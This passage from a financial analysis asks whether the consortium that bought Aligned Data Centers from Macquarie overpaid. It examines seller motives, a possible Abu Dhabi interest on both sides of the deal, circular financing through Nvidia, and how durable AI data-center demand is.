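The first premise is true and the second is reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow, because the same income can be worth different amounts to different owners. In the example above, a megawatt is worth $24.8 million to an investor who wants 8% a year but only $17.9 million to one who wants 10%. Both gain if the second sells to the first at any price in between. A fund that must soon return its investors' money can value a company less than a state investor that can wait decades.

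Two of the buyers, GIP and MGX, also knew what data centers cost and what tenants pay, because GIP was already an owner of CyrusOne and MGX had a stake in Vantage. They would have known less than Macquarie about Aligned's own problems, such as a late grid connection or an unhappy tenant. Buyers of a company this large normally examine its contracts closely before signing, but they can miss problems.

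MacroBusiness's better argument is the number of sales. Macquarie sold AirTrunk in 2024 and Aligned in 2025, and in December 2025 it was taking bids for an A$1.5 billion stake in data centers based in the Netherlands. An owner that expected prices to keep rising quickly might have kept at least one of these.

However, Macquarie was still investing in data centers during the same period. On 7 October 2025, eight days before the Aligned announcement, its asset management arm said it would invest up to $5 billion alongside Applied Digital in that company's first two sites for high-performance computing. It also kept stakes in other data center companies, including Netrality and VIRTUS. In a statement issued by Macquarie Asset Management at the closing, Moldan predicted surging demand for years to come, though sellers have an incentive to speak well of what they have just sold.

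Macquarie Capital, a separate arm of the group, has also been investing in data centers. Morningstar's *Australia's Macquarie Invests in Singaporean Data-Center Developer* (2026) reports that it took a stake of undisclosed size in Zerra DC, which has projects in Australia, Japan and India. The two companies are also part of a group building an Australian data center that Anthropic has leased. Macquarie Capital is a lead investor in KevlinX, a European data center company, but it sold its stake in the American company Prime Data Centers in the year to March 2026.

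Macquarie clearly did not expect demand to collapse soon. But many of its new investments are in developers or unfinished sites, while Aligned and AirTrunk were large, established companies when it sold them. Macquarie seems to prefer building data center companies to owning mature ones. This can be a sound business, since the builder takes risks that later owners avoid. It also depends on buyers who will pay high prices, and they are easiest to find in a bubble.

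If Macquarie was trying to sell at the top, it probably sold too early. CDC's valuation rose sharply in the second quarter of 2026, long after Macquarie had agreed to sell Aligned. A seller who had waited until that summer might have got a higher price, although investors became more cautious in the autumn.

### Whether Abu Dhabi was on both sides

A price is better evidence of value when the buyer and seller are unrelated. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund behind MGX, may also have been one of Aligned's existing investors. Murdoch does not name the co-investors or the holders of the remaining 30%. If Mubadala was among them, the same government had an interest in both sides of the deal.

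This would not necessarily have pushed the price up. Suppose Mubadala was selling 10% of Aligned, MGX was buying 40%, and the consortium paid $1 billion too much for the equity. Mubadala would receive an extra $100 million, but MGX would pay an extra $400 million. Abu Dhabi would lose $300 million if it had supplied all of MGX's money. It would gain from a high price only if it was selling more than it was buying, or if outside investors supplied most of MGX's share.

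An overlap would also weaken the argument about the informed seller. If an Abu Dhabi fund had already seen Aligned's accounts as a shareholder, and MGX could lawfully use what that fund had learned, Macquarie would have had a smaller information advantage over at least one buyer.

### Whether the money is circular

In circular financing, a supplier or customer funds a business whose spending or purchases return to it. A simple case, with invented numbers, has three steps:

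1. A chipmaker invests $10 billion in a neocloud.
2. The neocloud spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips.
3. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns part of the neocloud.

The chipmaker has paid for its own sales. It can still profit if the neocloud finds customers who pay to use the chips, much as a car company can profit by lending to people who buy its cars. If the neocloud doesn't find them, the chipmaker's shares in it become worthless. The chipmaker's sales will also have been a poor guide to demand, and other companies may already have built data centers because of them.

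Nvidia's plans with OpenAI come much closer to this than anything in the Aligned purchase. In September 2025 the companies announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 GW of systems using Nvidia's chips. The letter was not binding, but under its terms Nvidia would have been funding its own customer.

#### Where the consortium's money went

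The consortium's payment for Aligned's shares went to Macquarie's funds and the other sellers, who are investors with no particular reason to spend it on chips or cloud computing. Only the $5 billion for growth goes to Aligned, which will use it mainly for land, buildings, and electrical and cooling equipment, because its large tenants normally supply their own servers.

Nvidia could still benefit when those tenants fill the new buildings, but its own investment would probably be small compared with the resulting sales. If Nvidia indirectly owned 2% of Aligned, as in the earlier example, its share of the $5 billion would be $100 million. With 70% debt and a cost of $15 million per megawatt, Aligned could build about 1,110 MW, enough for about 460,000 GPUs at the density of Lambda's Kansas City site. At $30,000 each, which is also an invented number, the GPUs would cost tenants nearly $14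 billion. Nvidia's $100 million would be less than 1% of those sales.

Nvidia therefore has a strong interest in seeing these buildings go up, but tenants and their backers would have to pay for almost all the chips. Its known dealings, and those of the other two technology companies, are limited:

| Company | What it could sell to Aligned's tenants or rent from Aligned | What is on record |
|---|---|---|
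| Nvidia | Chips for tenants' servers | Lambda, an Aligned tenant, uses Nvidia's chips |
| Microsoft | Could rent data centers | MGX's chief executive says all the hyperscalers are customers, but gives no amounts |
| xAI | Could rent data centers | No lease with Aligned appears to be public |

The loop is closer with Lambda, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents from Aligned, because Nvidia took part in one of Lambda's funding rounds in early 2025. If Lambda could not pay its rent without money from Nvidia, that rent would be weak evidence of demand. But Nvidia and Lambda had this relationship well before the consortium agreed to buy Aligned, and it would exist whoever owned Aligned. If hyperscalers make up more than 80% of Aligned's business, they also matter far more to its income than neoclouds such as Lambda do.

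Microsoft's position is different because it pays rent from a large business of its own. Its decisions to help found AIP and to lease data centers both rest on the same forecast of how much computing its customers will want, so investors risk counting one forecast as two signs of confidence. If that forecast is wrong, AIP's investment and Microsoft's demand for space will suffer together.

The purchase is not a simple case of circular financing, but the same few companies appear as investors, suppliers and tenants, so their decisions are less independent than they look.

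### Whether demand will last

Demand was strong in 2025 and is much stronger now. Murdoch cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and CoreWeave would spend $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The first four alone plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The 2026 figure includes some spending unrelated to AI.

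Forecasts for later years are larger still. Goldman reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects $3 trillion to $4 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade, and that the consulting firm McKinsey estimates data centers will need nearly $7 trillion of investment. Nvidia sells the chips that much of this money would buy. Both figures describe what companies might spend, while data center owners need to know how much rent tenants will pay.

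Signed leases are better evidence. CDC, the Australian landlord, signed 625 MW of new contracts in the six months to September 2026, and its earnings rose 84%, according to Telecompaper's *Infratil lifts CDC earnings guidance as data centre capacity grows*. Customers have committed to pay for that space, although most of it hasn't opened yet.

CDC's contracts also show how much can depend on a single tenant. Its 555 MW contract with one customer, which helped raise its valuation in the spring, is almost certainly part of the 625 MW of new contracts. If so, that customer accounts for nearly 90% of them and about half of the 1.1 GW CDC has under contract. Aligned does not publish a similar breakdown, but it gets most of its business from the same small group of very large companies.

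#### Why a low vacancy rate would not settle it

The vacancy rate is the share of finished space that has no tenant. A low rate is good for landlords, and people often cite it to defend high prices, but it is weak evidence about demand in the 2030s. Hyperscalers often lease buildings before construction starts, so the rate can stay low while a surplus is forming. A hall also counts as occupied while its tenant pays rent, even if the servers inside are idle. The surplus would become visible only when leases ended or tenants began offering space they didn't need.

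A 15-year lease that starts in 2026 runs until 2041, so the landlord will collect rent through a downturn of several years unless the tenant has a right to leave early or goes bankrupt. This is the best reply to anyone who expects AI spending to fall soon, but it does much less to answer the worry that prices depend on high rents after the first lease. Those later rents made up nearly half of the value in the example above.

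Landlords hope tenants will renew because moving is expensive and sites with enough power are hard to find. Both points are reasonable, but tenants replace AI chips every few years and can install the new ones somewhere else. A building designed for the racks of 2026 may also need costly changes to suit those of 2041.

#### Tenants that are also builders

Hyperscalers build many data centers of their own, and they would probably want to fill those first. Suppose a company uses 10 GW, of which it owns 7 GW and rents 3 GW. If its needs fall by 10% and it keeps its own buildings full, it will let 1 GW of leases expire, and its landlords will lose a third of their business with it.

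These tenants have excellent credit, but their spending is starting to strain even their finances. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. Neither is likely to stop paying rent, but they may well become more reluctant to sign new leases, which Aligned needs for many of its planned sites.

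The shortage of electricity protects landlords for now. A rival can't take Aligned's tenants if it has to wait years for a grid connection. The shortage also makes overbuilding harder, because many proposed data centers will never get power. If utilities catch up in the 2030s, rents on older buildings should fall toward the level needed to cover the cost of a new one. Owners who paid extra for scarce power would then lose part of that premium, even if AI use was far higher than today.

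### Fink and the railroads

Larry Fink of BlackRock said on CNBC the day before the deal was announced that "there's a bubble in investing," according to Goldman, but he questioned whether that was a bad thing. He argued that the United States needs these investments to lead in AI.

Fink seems to have meant a surge of capital, which is not a bubble in the sense used here. He may be right that the country needs the data centers, but it could benefit from them even if their owners lost money. BlackRock also earns fees for managing such investments, so he is not a neutral judge.

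MacroBusiness makes the opposite case with American railroads, which transformed the economy without making all their investors rich. It says railroad stocks bought in 1864 were worth the same amount more than three decades later. The comparison leaves out dividends. A stock that paid 5% a year and ended at its starting price still returned 5% a year, and a data center's owner also expects much of the return to come as income. But MacroBusiness also notes that its figure overstates how well railroad investors did, because dozens of major companies went bankrupt during that time.

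The railroads are a useful warning that when several companies build for the same customers, the customers can get most of the benefit through lower prices. Data center landlords avoid this as long as sites with power remain scarce. MacroBusiness does not estimate Aligned's rents or value, so its article gives reasons to worry about the whole industry but does not show that the consortium overpaid.

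### What evidence would decide the question

The most useful evidence would concern rents and the people who pay them:

| Evidence | Would support the price | Would suggest a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Rents on new and renewed leases | They keep up with the increases in older leases | They fall well below what existing tenants pay |
| New construction | Tenants sign before building starts | Landlords build without tenants and count on selling at a profit |
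| Tenants' finances | Their own customers' payments cover the rent | They need new investors or loans to pay it |
| Unused space | Tenants keep what they have leased | Tenants sublet halls or pay to leave early |
| Aligned's leases | It has 2 to 3 GW leased at good rents | It has much less than 2 GW leased |

The range in the last row comes from the earlier calculation at 15 times earnings, the multiple that roughly matched CDC's independent valuation. A buyer that accepted a lower return could justify the price with fewer leases.

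So far, contracts like CDC's favor the buyers. The main signs of trouble in late 2026 have come from investors. QTS cut its planned debt sale, and AIP is reportedly considering a lower offer for Stack's data centers. These are good reasons for caution, but investors can pay less for a building whose rent has not changed. In the example at the start of this section, if a buyer required a return of 9% a year instead of 8%, the value of a megawatt would fall from $24.8 million to $20.8 million, or 16%, even if every tenant still paid in full.
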